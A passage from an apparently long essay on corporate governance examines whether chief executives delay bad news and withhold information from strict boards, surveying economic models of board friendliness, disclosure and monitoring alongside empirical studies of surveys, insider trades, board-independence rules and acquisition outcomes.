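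Other models include different ways to distort information. In Fenghua Song and Anjan Thakor's 2006 model, the chief executive controls how precise the board's information about his projects is, and he sometimes makes that information less precise to protect his reputation. The directors also worry about their reputations, which makes them too ready to approve projects in booms and too ready to reject them in slumps. In a 2012 model by Hermalin and Weisbach, better information helps owners decide whether to keep an executive, but it also adds risk to his career. He demands more pay for bearing that risk, or spends effort on looking good. Beyond some point, more disclosure reduces the firm's value.

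The 2003 model also assumes that the chief executive cannot lie about his reading. If he could, he might tell the directors what they already believed. Canice Prendergast described this problem in 1993 in a model of "yes men". A boss who can't observe the truth judges a worker by how closely the worker's report matches the boss's own opinion, so the worker gains by guessing that opinion and repeating it. Stronger rewards make the worker try harder to find things out, but also make him less honest about what he finds. A board that judged its chief executive this way could learn very little from him, even if he reported constantly.

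### Do firms release bad news late?

Researchers can rarely see what a manager knew or when, so they look for signs of delay in share prices. Suppose a firm's managers gradually release good news worth 5% of its share price. Investors may already have raised the price by 3% before the official announcement, which then adds only 2%. If the managers withhold equally bad news until they have to release it, the price falls by the full 5% on the day of the announcement.

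Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for this difference in how the market reacted to dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. Bad news moved prices more than good news did, and they concluded that managers on average delay bad news. NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a course review from a university in Taiwan, credits them with ruling out four rival explanations but questions their assumption that markets are efficient. The objection is fair, because if investors overreact to bad news, the price will fall further even when managers release it promptly.

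Some executives admit to delaying bad news in the hope that good news will arrive in the next period and investors won't notice. Ling cites this finding from the published 2005 version of *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004), for which Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives. People seldom admit to this without having done it, so the survey is good evidence that delay happens, but it is weaker evidence about the motive. The executives' answers mostly supported explanations based on the share price, with only modest support for those based on bonuses or debt.

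The evidence is less consistent than these two studies suggest. In *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) described earlier findings as conflicting and attributed this to the difficulty of observing what managers know. They used short selling as an indirect measure. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, expecting the price to fall, so unusually heavy short selling suggests that a firm has bad news it hasn't announced. The researchers found that managers withhold such news, but less where the risk of a lawsuit is high.

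Researchers also disagree about whether Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule of 2000 that requires firms to release news to all investors at once, reduced the delay of bad news. The gap between reactions to bad and good news narrowed after the rule took effect, which could mean that managers had stopped delaying bad news. John Campbell, an accounting professor, found this puzzling, according to the University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, because a manager who tells nobody complies with the rule. He and his co-authors noticed that, at about the same time, more firms had begun to forecast a range, such as 2 to 6 cents a share, instead of a single figure, and to publish forecasts together with the previous quarter's earnings. After allowing for these changes, they found that the rule had little effect on delay. The gap also depends on how much good news leaks early, so a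 rule that stopped managers from leaking it to favoured analysts would narrow the gap even if they held back bad news for just as long.

### Does job security make executives more candid?

If managers delay bad news because they fear dismissal, those with less to lose should delay it less. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Career Concerns Affect the Delay of Bad News Disclosure?* Using several measures of career concerns, they found that managers with stronger concerns delayed bad news more. They also collected by hand, from S&P 1500 firms' filings, the severance pay each chief executive would receive if dismissed. Chief executives who would receive a large enough payment did not delay bad news.

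The severance payment has to be large. Terry College of Business' *The softer side of severance pay* reports that it must be three to four times annual compensation, and that it makes more difference to younger chief executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them. The University of Georgia's account of an earlier draft gives about $8 million, or nine times a typical salary. The figures may be compatible, since salary is only part of compensation. Eight million dollars is not much for a company considering a $14 billion acquisition, and the company pays it only if it dismisses the chief executive. That makes severance look far cheaper than the rewards for disclosure in the 2007 model, which had to compensate the chief executive for giving up control. It is less clear that severance would make him franker about a deal he still hoped to do.

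Firms that offer generous severance agreements may differ in other ways that make them more open. Ling warns that the link between these agreements and earlier disclosure may not be causal, and one of Ling's results supports the warning. Some agreements pay whenever the firm dismisses the executive without cause. Others, known as golden parachutes, pay only if the dismissal follows a change in control. Ling found earlier disclosure of bad news among chief executives who had only the first kind, but not among those who had both. Both groups would be paid if the board dismissed them for poor results, so if that protection caused earlier disclosure, both groups should have disclosed earlier.

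Two other results fit the insurance explanation better. The link in Ling's data was stronger for chief executives whose pay varied a lot with performance. In a bad year, such an executive earns little by staying, so severance is worth more by comparison. *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?* found that severance did not increase disclosure of bad news among the quarter of managers with the most to lose, financially or otherwise, by leaving.

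Court decisions provide a cleaner test because firms do not choose them. Courts in some US states adopted the Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine, which makes it harder for managers who know trade secrets to join or start a rival company. Ali, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Restrictions on Managers' Outside Employment Opportunities and Asymmetric Disclosure*, compared firms' disclosures before and after their home states adopted the doctrine. On average, firms withheld more bad news relative to good. The increase came from managers whose main worry was losing their current job, which had become harder to replace. Managers who mainly wanted a promotion elsewhere withheld less, presumably because they had less reason to impress rivals who were now less able to hire them. The doctrine's protection of trade secrets could also change what firms are willing to publish, but it would not easily explain why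 the two groups moved in opposite directions. Both effects were smaller where outsiders watched a firm's disclosures more closely.

*Managerial Career Concerns, Information Withholding, and Corporate Dividend Policies* uses the same court decisions and finds that dividends became 9% less responsive to changes in earnings. Dividend increases and cuts both became less informative, so managers seem to have withheld good news as well as bad. Dye's model doesn't predict this. The 2003 model comes closer, since the executive in it avoids giving the board anything that could later count against him. Managers can also share information but change its tone. Arslan-Ayaydin, Bishara and colleagues measured career concerns by how strictly courts enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, and found that stronger concerns led managers to make their earnings announcements sound more positive.

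Threats from outside the firm can lead managers either to withhold bad news or to release it. *Activism* (2017), a post on DealLawyers.com, describes a study in which managers were more likely to withhold negative forecasts after activist hedge funds had targeted their firms and put their careers at risk. Research by Shuping Chen, Bin Miao and Kristen Valentine, summarized by the American Accounting Association, found that managers who feared an imminent takeover instead volunteered bad news, apparently to deter buyers. This is some of the better evidence that managers have their jobs in mind, because they released bad news when it helped them keep those jobs.

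In a 2025 paper, Mukherjee, Wang and Okur found that more able managers tend to be slower to report bad news, and that lenders and investors tolerate this more readily at companies with a culture of integrity. These managers may have more reputation to lose, or they may rightly think they can fix the problem before anyone needs to hear about it.

### Are directors kept waiting too?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what firms tell investors. When a firm announces bad news late, its board may have known about it months earlier and agreed to wait, so the delay doesn't show that the chief executive kept anything from the directors.

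A chief executive might keep more from his board than from investors, because the penalties for deceiving investors are heavier. Marinovic and Varas, who model disclosure under the threat of litigation, give the example of Toyota, which paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into its handling of unintended acceleration in its cars. An executive who fails to mention a problem to his own board rarely risks anything comparable. But he might also tell directors more, because they can question him, his subordinates and the auditors, and because he can tell them about a failing product without alerting competitors. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more, so estimates of how long executives withhold bad news from investors can't serve as estimates for boards.

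The severance results are more relevant, because directors are responsible for dismissing chief executives. If directors always heard bad news first, chief executives would gain little job security by keeping it from investors. They might still gain some, since a sudden fall in the share price can force directors to dismiss a chief executive they would have preferred to keep. Unless that pressure fully explains the severance results, some chief executives must be keeping bad news from their boards as well.

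## When does a strict board learn more?

Adams and Ferreira's case for a friendly board depends on two features of their 2007 model. The chief executive knows things that the directors can rarely find out without him, and if he keeps quiet, he usually still makes the decision. Many firms lack one or the other of these features. Some directors know things that the chief executive doesn't, or can investigate without his help. And a chief executive who needs the board's approval for an acquisition can't get it by withholding information. Economists have modeled each of these differences, and in several of the models shareholders can do best with a strict board.

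### When the directors know something too

In *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, Harris and Raviv (2005) divide the relevant knowledge between executives and outside directors. The executives, some of whom sit on the board, learn a fact *a* in the course of their work. Outside directors can learn a different fact, *p*, but only with effort. Their example is a finance professor who understands investment decisions better than the managers do, but has to study the firm's projects before applying that knowledge. The most profitable size for an investment is *a* + *p*, and profit falls with the square of any deviation from it. The executives want the investment to be larger than this by an amount *b*.

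Whichever group controls the board can make the decision or hand it to the other group. The group that doesn't decide can report what it knows, but this is cheap talk, so it gives only a rough account. If outsiders decide, they learn only part of what the insiders know. If insiders decide, they learn only part of what the outsiders know, and their bias also distorts the decision.

Suppose a firm is choosing how many plants to build, and its executives want one more than shareholders do. What the executives know can change the best number by up to 24, and what the outside directors know can change it by up to 10. If the outside directors have gathered their information, Harris and Raviv's formulas give an average loss (the squared error in the number of plants) of 5.8 with outsiders in control and 3.8 with insiders in control. If we swap the two ranges, so that the outsiders' knowledge matters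 more, the losses become 3.0 and 6.1.

Insider control can even give outside directors more reason to gather information. In the first case, outsiders who had learned nothing would leave the decision to the insiders whoever was in control, and the loss would be 9.3. Learning *p* reduces that loss by 5.5 if insiders are in control, but by only 3.5 if outsiders are.

The outsiders do worse because, once they are well informed, they hand over too few decisions. The executives' taste for size worries them least when *p* is high, so executives who are given a decision infer that *p* is high and build for a high *p*. Outsiders who know that *p* is low therefore keep the decision, even though they have only a rough idea of *a*. If *p* could change the best number of plants by at most 4, outsiders in control would lose 2.6 on average if they learned *p*, but 2.3 if they never looked into it.

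Once their bias, b, exceeds about 29% of the range of *a*, insiders tell an outsider-controlled board nothing. Shareholders still want outsiders in control, because the insiders' bias would cost them more than the outsiders' ignorance. The effects of a smaller bias are less predictable. In some of Harris and Raviv's numerical cases, increasing the bias shifts the choice towards insider control, because the insiders' reports lose more information than the outsiders' do.

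Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010) point out in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* that the directors in the model above never try to find out what the executives know. In their own model, some directors monitor and others look for new ideas. Adding monitors makes the board more likely to uncover the chief executive's information, whatever he chooses to tell it, but less likely to discover anything he doesn't know. A board with many monitors has few ideas of its own, so it is more willing to leave the decision to him. A strongly biased chief executive who could pick the directors might pick more monitors than shareholders would, because he would rather make the decision under scrutiny than leave it to the board.

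### When the directors can search for themselves

Directors who get on well with the chief executive may hear more from him, but they also have less reason to investigate for themselves. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2019) study this trade-off in *Biased Boards*, where directors differ in how much they want to invest. Neutral directors want what shareholders want, while friendly directors want to invest more, as the chief executive does. Antagonistic directors want to invest less, perhaps because they represent lenders or fear for their reputations if a large project fails.

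The market for a project is equally likely to be good or bad. The best investment is 1 in a good market and 0 in a bad one. When nobody is sure which it is, the best investment equals the probability that the market is good. The chief executive has a forecast that is right with probability q, and he wants to invest b more than shareholders do. The directors first try to find out whether the market is good, and if they fail, they ask him.

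Suppose the executive's forecast is right 70% of the time and b is 0.25. Neutral directors would invest 0.3 if they believed the forecast was bad and 0.7 if they believed it was good. If the forecast is bad, he wants to invest 0.55, which is closer to 0.7 than to 0.3, so he would claim it was good. The directors know this, so they ignore him and invest 0.5.

Slightly friendly directors, who want to invest 0.05 more than shareholders do, would instead invest either 0.35 or 0.75. The executive's preferred 0.55 is halfway between the two, so he no longer gains by lying. In general, he tells the truth as long as his bias exceeds the directors' by no more than q − ½.

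The friendly directors hear everything the executive knows, so they have less reason to search. Let e be the directors' chance of discovering the truth, and suppose their effort costs them 0.03e². If shareholders give each board the shareholding that suits it best, the friendly directors discover the truth 19% of the time and the neutral ones 54%. Part of the gap arises because the neutral directors would get 26% of the firm and the friendly ones only 11%. Shareholders still do about 2% better with the friendly board.

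A strict board can serve shareholders better when the chief executive knows less. If his forecast were right only 55% of the time and b were 0.04, he would tell neutral directors the truth, but it would be worth little. Shareholders would then do better with directors antagonistic enough to stop him from being honest, because those directors would search harder. With the same search cost, however, shareholders would gain less than 0.02%. A more useful lesson is that they shouldn't give up much to win the confidence of a chief executive who knows little.

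In a 2024 summary of *Biased Boards*, the three economists predict that long-serving chief executives, who should know more about their firms, will have friendlier boards. They say existing evidence supports this, but Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model makes much the same prediction, since a long-serving chief executive has usually done well.

A neutral board could get the same candour by making a promise. Suppose it lets the chief executive choose between investing 0.35 and 0.75, and promises to accept his choice. He picks 0.35 after a bad forecast and 0.75 after a good one, so the firm invests exactly what it would with the friendly directors. If directors cannot search, shareholders do equally well under either arrangement.

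Some firms have rules that resemble this promise, such as spending limits within which a chief executive can decide alone (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2021, *The value of board commitment*). Baldenius, Meng and Qiu also think that staggered boards, where only some directors face re-election each year, may find promises easier to keep because they deal with the chief executive for longer. Two studies they cite found that staggered boards monitor less, which critics treat as a defect. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu suggest that these boards may communicate better instead, though neither study measured communication.

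When directors can make such promises and also search, shareholders never want a friendly board. The amounts directors offer depend on what the chief executive wants, so a more antagonistic board doesn't distort them, and it searches harder. But if the chief executive is poorly informed, directors who can fall back on his choice may not search hard enough, so shareholders are sometimes better off with a board that can't make such promises.

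### When the chief executive designs the test

In all of these models, the chief executive already has information to share or withhold. But before a firm enters a new market, often nobody knows whether the project will be profitable, and the chief executive commissions research to find out. He may choose the due-diligence team, the focus group or the design of a drug trial. In a 2025 model of this case, a strict board can get a more useful report than a friendly one.

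Suppose a project's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Shareholders want to accept every project worth more than 0. The chief executive likes running a bigger firm, so he wants to accept every project worth more than −0.5. The directors' threshold is 0 for a neutral board and higher for a strict one. If the project is novel, the chief executive sets a pass mark before anyone knows the project's value. The directors learn only whether the project passed, and he can't falsify the result.

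With a pass mark of m, the projects that pass are worth (1 + m)/2 on average. The directors approve them if that average reaches their threshold, so the chief executive chooses the lowest mark he wants that they will accept:

- With a neutral board, he sets the mark at −0.5, exactly where he wants it. The projects that pass are worth 0.25 on average, so the directors approve them all. They know that some will lose money, but they can't tell which, and it would cost shareholders more to reject them all.
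- A board with a threshold of 0.25 changes nothing, because an average of 0.25 is just enough.
- A board with a threshold of 0.5 would reject everything that passed a mark of −0.5. He has to raise the mark to 0, which brings the average up to 0.5. Every project that passes is now worth having.

The strict board has learned what shareholders most need to know, which is whether the project makes or loses money. An even stricter board would do harm. A threshold of 0.6, for example, would raise the mark to 0.2, and the firm would lose projects worth between 0 and 0.2.

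Strictness also hurts shareholders when projects are routine. The directors can see what each of these projects is worth, so the chief executive has no test to design. A board with a threshold of 0.5 rejects routine projects worth between 0 and 0.5, all of which shareholders want. Shareholders lose an average of 0.0625 per routine project as a result. A neutral board makes no mistakes on routine projects, but shareholders lose the same amount per novel project because it approves those worth between −0.5 and 0. The strict board therefore beats the neutral one only if fewer than half of all projects are routine.

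A slightly less strict board can do better than both. If exactly half of projects are routine, a threshold of 0.4 reduces the average loss from 0.031 to 0.025. As the share of routine projects rises further, the best threshold falls gradually to 0.375, then drops to 0 when about 57% of projects are routine. A threshold between 0 and 0.25 is never best, because such a board turns down good routine projects without getting a better report on novel ones. The model therefore predicts two clusters of firms, one with neutral boards and one with markedly strict boards.

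### Why a high hurdle can replace a strict board

A neutral board could avoid both kinds of mistake if it could commit in advance to approving a novel project only if its expected value is at least 0.5, and a routine project if it is worth at least 0. The chief executive would then set his pass mark at 0, and the firm would undertake exactly the projects that shareholders want. This may help explain why firms often demand higher returns from innovations than from ordinary investments.

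But suppose the chief executive ignores the board's announcement and sets the mark at −0.5 anyway. The directors then face a project worth 0.25 on average. Rejecting it would lose shareholders 0.25, so directors who care only about shareholders will approve it. The chief executive can foresee this, so the announcement has no effect on him. Directors whose bias gives them a threshold of 0.5 would prefer to reject the project, so their refusal is credible without an announcement. A binding hurdle also makes refusal credible, and at a lower cost, because the board can apply it to novel projects alone.

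A board that can commit in advance to how it will act therefore doesn't need to be friendly in *Biased Boards* or strict here. In *Biased Boards*, the chief executive already has a forecast, and a promise can reassure him that the directors won't use it to invest much less than he would like. Here he has yet to choose a test, and the promise works as a threat that gives him a reason to choose a demanding one.

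Boards would probably find it easier to keep the threat to turn down doubtful projects than the promise of unchanged monitoring that would have restored candour in Adams and Ferreira's model. Keeping that promise required directors to ignore a damaging fact. Directors who judge many proposals have a reason to enforce a hurdle, because if they gave in once, the chief executive would learn to ignore it. That reason is weaker for a single, very large deal such as Quaker Oats.

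Directors who can check a novel project themselves don't need to be as strict. Suppose that checking costs them 0.25 times the chance that it will change their decision. They will then find it worth checking to reject projects that fall more than 0.25 short of their threshold. A neutral board would stop everything below −0.25, instead of −0.5. A board with a threshold of 0.25, which achieved nothing before, would now stop every novel project that loses money. It would also reject fewer good routine projects than a board with a threshold of 0.5.

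### How much depends on the test and the veto?

The 2025 model assumes that the chief executive knows no more than the directors when he chooses the test. If Coca-Cola's chief executive already suspected that Gatorade would fail in Brazil, he could have tested it in Mexico instead. Even strict directors might learn little from the result unless they knew enough to ask why he had chosen Mexico. The model therefore fits a market new to everyone better than one where the firm's staff have worked for years.

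Whether the executive can withhold the report matters less, because the directors know that it exists and the unraveling argument therefore applies in full. The main results also hold if he can misrepresent the report at a cost.

The board's veto matters just as much. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who tells the board nothing usually still makes the decision, but in the 2025 model he gets no project unless the board approves one. Large acquisitions are closer to the 2025 model. Coca-Cola's management, for example, could not have bought Quaker without the board's approval.

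A 2003 experiment by Gillette and colleagues, which Harris and Raviv describe, supports the idea that a veto can work even for directors who know nothing. Insiders knew whether each project was good and preferred to accept them all. Outsiders had no information but could veto any project, and the average project lost money. In theory, either the outsiders could veto everything or only the good projects could go through, and the second happened "in the vast majority of times". Harris and Raviv suspect that participants would have accepted every project if the average one had made money. The neutral board above makes the same mistake when it approves everything that passes the chief executive's lenient test.

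### A case for weak monitoring without advice

Feng, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Looking the Other Way*, give a different reason for weak monitoring, which applies even if directors have no advice to give. In their model, a firm sees what a manager produces but not how good his projects are. A manager with a good project can pass it off as a mediocre one and work less, so the firm has to pay him extra to accept a demanding target. More able managers collect more of this extra pay. Monitoring reduces it, which saves the firm money on its current manager but makes the firm less attractive to able candidates. Too much monitoring therefore lowers the firm's value even if monitoring costs nothing.

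Feng and colleagues tested this by measuring monitoring partly by how many directors had joined the board since the chief executive took office. Firms with weaker monitoring spent more on research and had more valuable patents. Firm value rose with monitoring up to a point and then fell. The researchers treat research and patents as signs of an able manager, but a firm with promising research might choose a lenient board for reasons unrelated to who runs it. The results are better evidence that monitoring can be too strict than that it drives able managers away.

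In the models that do concern communication, the best board varies with what the chief executive controls and what the directors can do without him:

| Model | What the chief executive controls | Can the board commit? | Can it search for itself? | Best board for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Ferreira (2007) | Whether to reveal what he knows | No | Rarely, without his help | Friendly, if he values control enough to keep quiet otherwise |
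| Harris and Raviv | How precisely he reports what he knows | No | Yes, but only for facts he lacks | Outsider-controlled, unless insiders' knowledge matters much more |
| *Biased Boards* | Whether he reports his forecast honestly | No | Yes | Neutral if his bias is small or large; in between, friendly if he is well informed and antagonistic if not |
| Baldenius and colleagues (2021) | Which of the permitted investments to pick | Yes | Yes | Neutral or antagonistic |
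| 2025 model | What the test can reveal | No | No | Strict if enough projects are novel, otherwise neutral |
| 2025 model with binding hurdles | What the test can reveal | Yes | No | Neutral |

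## Is there direct evidence that executives tell strict boards less?

A direct test would compare what chief executives knew with what they told their directors, at firms with strict boards and at firms with friendly ones. Researchers can seldom observe either. Executives brief directors in closed meetings and private calls, so Adams and Ferreira suggested testing other predictions of their model instead. Even a full set of board papers would show only what executives told directors, not everything they knew. For example, the minutes of Coca-Cola's meeting on 21 November 2000 might show that management had told the directors how much Powerade would bring in a forced sale, but not whether management had also seen a worse estimate and left it out.

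The test would also need some boards to become stricter for reasons unrelated to the chief executive. Directors may monitor secretive executives more closely, in which case strict boards would hear less than friendly ones even if strictness had no effect on what executives say.

Three studies come close to testing this, but none observed what executives told a board. One surveyed directors about how well informed they felt, another inferred what directors knew from their share trades, and the third examined what firms told investors after the 2003 rules forced them to add independent directors.

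### Do directors who monitor feel less informed?

Adams (2009), one of the two economists who developed the friendly-board model, put the question to directors in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*. In 2006 she wrote to the home address of every director and chief executive of a company listed in Sweden who lived in the country. She received replies from 502 directors (37%) and 126 chief executives and deputies (30%). Sweden's statistics bureau collected the answers and removed the names.

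Adams asked the directors to rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that management had given them enough information about a recent strategic decision. The average was 4.8, so most were fairly content. They also rated how far they agreed that the chief executive often asked for their advice (average 4.0) and that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy (average 2.5).

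Directors whom the chief executive often consulted felt better informed. After Adams controlled for firm size, industry and the director's experience, each extra point on the advice statement was associated with about 24% higher odds of a higher rating for information. Each extra point on the monitoring statement was associated with about 8% lower odds, but this could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 21% lower odds to 7% higher. The survey therefore supports a link between advice and information, but leaves open whether monitoring reduces the information directors receive.

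Monitoring did seem to matter more for directors whose main employer was in the same industry as the firm. Among them, those who monitored more felt less well informed, though the difference from other directors was significant only at the 10% level. The friendly-board theory could explain this, since a chief executive has most to fear from a monitor who understands the business. But such a director is also more likely to notice that something is missing, whereas an outsider may call the information sufficient because he doesn't know what else to ask for. The whole survey has this weakness, because a chief executive who successfully hides a report will leave his directors satisfied. Adams didn't ask chief executives whether they gave directors enough information, because she doubted that they would admit to withholding it.

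Directors and chief executives also disagreed about who usually made the final decision on strategy. Directors mostly agreed that the board did (4.9) and mostly disagreed that management did (2.9), while chief executives gave management a higher score (3.9) than the board (3.5). Because the two groups differ on something this basic, their impressions of how much information they exchange deserve some caution.

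The direction of the effects is also unclear. A chief executive may inform directors because he wants their advice, or he may consult the directors who already know most. Cheerful directors may rate everything highly. Adams did check whether her results depended on which kinds of directors answered the survey, and her main conclusions held up.

Monitoring had a clearer link with participation. Directors who monitored more were less likely to say that they had voiced their views, and felt that management valued their contributions to strategy less. Chief executives who thought their boards spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy also valued directors' input less. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive talks to the board only because its advice is worth having, so he should tell little to a board whose advice he doesn't value. But he may instead have stopped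 listening to some directors because their advice was poor, which left them little to do except evaluate him.

Two other results fit the model less neatly. Directors who said their board usually made the final decision also said the chief executive consulted them more, whereas in the model a board that often takes control of decisions hears less. These directors also reported less monitoring, and Adams suggests that powerful boards cut back on it to keep the chief executive talking. A simpler explanation for the extra consultation is that a chief executive who needs the board's approval has to talk to it, as in the models where the board has a veto.

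The other result is that directors who called the chief executive a friend said that he asked for their advice much more often, but they did not report monitoring him any less. This differs from the model, in which a friendly board gets information because it monitors less. The economist Bengt Holmström has argued that directors need executives' trust to get information, and that too much interference destroys that trust. Trust between friends might survive a good deal of monitoring, or the directors might be poor judges of how lenient they are with their friends.

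Friendship is also hard to identify from outside. Adams could check whether 187 of the directors had attended the same university as their chief executive. The correlation between sharing a university and calling him a friend was only 0.15, so researchers who infer friendships from shared universities will misclassify many directors.

### Do independent directors know less than executives?

Researchers can use share trades to study what directors don't know without having to ask them. Ravina and Sapienza's *What Do Independent Directors Know?* cites Warren Buffett's complaint that executives often withhold information from independent directors. If he is right, those directors should be much worse than executives at judging when to buy the company's shares. US law requires both groups to report their trades, and Ravina and Sapienza collected about 528,000 of them, made at 10,654 firms from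 1986 to 2003.

Shares bought by executives beat the market by an average of 12.1% over the next 180 trading days, compared with about 10.0% for shares bought by independent directors of the same firm. Buffett's complaint looks exaggerated, at least for directors who trade. Some of the profit may not have required inside knowledge, since both groups tended to buy after the price had fallen. But the gap between the two groups was much the same after Ravina and Sapienza controlled for the firm's size and how highly the market valued it.

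The true gap in knowledge may be wider. Executives cut back their trading around earnings announcements more than directors did, possibly because they feared breaking insider-trading rules, so they may have left their best information unused. In an average firm, only about half of the independent directors traded in a given year, and a director whom the chief executive tells nothing has less reason to trade, so the least informed directors may be missing from the data. Trading profits also measure only one kind of knowledge. A Coca-Cola director could have known in 2000 that the shares were cheap without knowing what foreign bottlers thought of Gatorade.

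Sales are harder to interpret, because people also sell shares to spread their risks. On average, neither group beat the market when selling. But both did when they sold ahead of a sharp fall in the price, or around the time the firm had to correct its past earnings. Some independent directors must have learned of bad news before investors did, so a late announcement doesn't always mean that the board was told late too. But the directors' sales don't show how long the executives had already known.

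We also can't tell from the trades who informed the directors. Independent directors on the audit committee earned 1.9 percentage points more on their purchases than other independent directors of the same firm. The audit committee's job is to monitor, so the monitors seem to have known more than their colleagues. But they also meet the auditors, who can tell them things the chief executive has not. Adams and Ferreira's model allows for directors who learn the facts without the chief executive's help, so the result doesn't contradict it.

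Ravina and Sapienza also compared firms by the strength of shareholders' rights, using an index that counts provisions restricting those rights. Executives beat the market by 21% at firms with the weakest rights, where independent directors lagged furthest behind them. The gap disappeared at firms with the strongest rights. Ravina and Sapienza interpret this as evidence that directors know more in better-governed firms, which would count against the theory if good governance meant a strict board. However, executives at the firms with the strongest rights did not clearly beat the market themselves, so directors had no clear advantage to match. The index also measures how well a firm protects its managers from shareholders, which is weak evidence of how hard its directors monitor.

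The result counts more against the idea that secure executives are franker. Many of the provisions in the index, such as takeover defences, protect executives' jobs, yet directors lagged furthest behind at the firms with the most of these provisions. But executives at those firms may have had more to hide.

### What happened when firms had to add independent directors?

Suppose the firms affected by the 2003 rules had chosen friendly boards so that their chief executives would share information with directors. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that some of those executives would have stopped doing so once their boards became more independent.

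Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, followed up to 1,849 firms from 2000 to 2004, starting before anyone could have expected the rules. About 30% of the firms began without a majority of independent directors. At those firms, the average share of independent directors rose from 40% to 58%, compared with a rise from 72% to 74% at the others. To separate the changes the rules required from those firms chose, the researchers calculated the smallest increase each firm needed to comply. A board of five with two independent directors, for example, needed one more, or 20% of its seats.

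Armstrong and colleagues measured secrecy mainly through the stock market. Dealers sell shares for slightly more than they pay for them, partly to protect themselves against customers who know more than they do. The researchers estimated how much of the difference was due to this protection. The typical increase in independent directors at affected firms reduced that amount by about 6%, which suggests that less information remained private. These firms also published earnings forecasts more often, and more analysts followed them. The quality of their accounts, judged by how closely reported earnings matched cash flows, did not clearly change.

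Other reforms took effect at about the same time, and any of them might have made firms more open. Armstrong and colleagues therefore matched 328 firms that were exempt from the majority rule, because one shareholder or group controlled them, with 328 similar firms that were not. Dealers' fear of better-informed traders fell less at the exempt firms, even though those firms still had to obey the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the Act is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The comparison doesn't prove that the majority rule was responsible, because the exempt firms were also exempt from several of the exchanges' other rules.

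If the finding is right, firms can make it easier for outsiders to learn about them when their boards need them to. Some of the improvement came before the boards changed, perhaps because managers had to share more information to attract independent directors.

But disclosure to investors and disclosure to the board could move in opposite directions. Armstrong and colleagues expect managers to share information with independent directors mainly when it doesn't help directors to monitor them. Directors who distrust what they hear in private have good reason to press for public forecasts, because analysts will check them and managers can face legal action if they mislead. A rise in public disclosure could therefore equally mean that directors were making up for getting less from the chief executive in private, or that he had become more open with everyone.

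Armstrong and colleagues came closest to the friendly-board theory when they looked at entrenched managers, who are hard to remove and so better able to resist a new board. They identified these managers by the share of the firm that insiders owned and by how many of its independent directors had joined during the chief executive's tenure. When the rules forced firms with entrenched managers to add independent directors, the firms' forecasts became less precise than those of other affected firms, and to some extent less frequent. The other measures of openness did not show this pattern.

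A chief executive whose directors had mostly joined during his tenure probably had a friendly board, so the theory would expect him in particular to say less when strangers joined it. But his forecasts went to investors, and he may not have feared the new directors. He may just have found it easier than other chief executives to ignore their requests for more disclosure.

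## What does intense monitoring cost in acquisitions, innovation and advice?

Another, indirect test is to look at the quality of firms' decisions. If a strict board hears less from its chief executive, it should give worse advice, and its firm should make worse decisions where advice matters, such as in acquisitions and research. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, looked for these effects in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies, from 1998 to 2006. They found that boards that monitored intensely were better monitors but worse advisers, and that their firms were worth less on balance.

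They counted a board as monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three monitoring committees (audit, compensation and nominating). If each committee has three members, all independent, there are nine seats to fill. On a board with only four independent directors, at least three of them must take two or more seats, so the board is monitoring-intensive. A board with nine independent directors can't be, because at least five of them would need two seats each, which makes ten. A firm can therefore make its board less monitoring-intensive by adding independent directors. The measure shows how heavily committee work falls on each director, but it is only a loose guide to how strict the board is.

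The reforms of 2002 and 2003 reserved most of these seats for independent directors, and many boards gave more work to the independent directors they already had. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, 48% of S&P 1500 firms met the definition of intense monitoring in 2000, 65% in 2004 and 61% in 2011. In a sample of 40 large firms, the three committees together met 12 times in 2000 and 19 times in 2011.

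### Better monitoring, worse acquisitions

The following estimates come from *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, a draft from January 2009. They exclude financial firms and utilities, and control for other features of the firm and its board.

| Outcome (2009 draft) | Difference at firms with monitoring-intensive boards | Average for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new chief executive in a given year | 1.5 percentage points higher | 12.2% |
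| Chance that the chief executive is overpaid | 3.5 points lower | 50.7% |
| Announcement return on an acquisition | 1.5 points lower | −0.75% |
| Chance that this return is positive | 9.8 points lower | 47.7% |
| Tobin's q | 0.11 lower | 2.10 |

Monitoring-intensive boards replaced chief executives more readily after bad results. When a firm's shares did one standard deviation worse than usual against the market, the chance of a new chief executive rose by 3.3 percentage points at firms with these boards and 1.2 points at the others. The draft counts every change of chief executive, including ordinary retirements, so these figures overstate the number of dismissals. A board that reacts more strongly to a bad year may also be punishing the chief executive for bad luck.

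Faleye and colleagues called a chief executive overpaid if he earned more than the firm's size, performance, growth prospects and risk would predict. This excess was about 4.6 points smaller under monitoring-intensive boards. The reduction came from shares and options, with no clear change in cash pay. But his pay didn't follow the firm's performance any more closely. Firms with monitoring-intensive boards also had cleaner accounts. Accountants record many items before cash changes hands, using estimates that managers can skew, and unexplained items of this kind were smaller at these firms.

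The main evidence on advice comes from 776 acquisitions, each worth at least $150 million. For a buyer worth $6.6 billion, the average for the whole sample, a return 1.5 points lower would cost shareholders about $100 million per deal. In the draft, deals under monitoring-intensive boards also took longer to complete, but the difference was not statistically significant. Faleye and colleagues still listed slower completion among their findings in a later summary of the paper. The published paper adds evidence of weaker innovation, as firms with monitoring-intensive boards spent less on research and received lower-quality patents.

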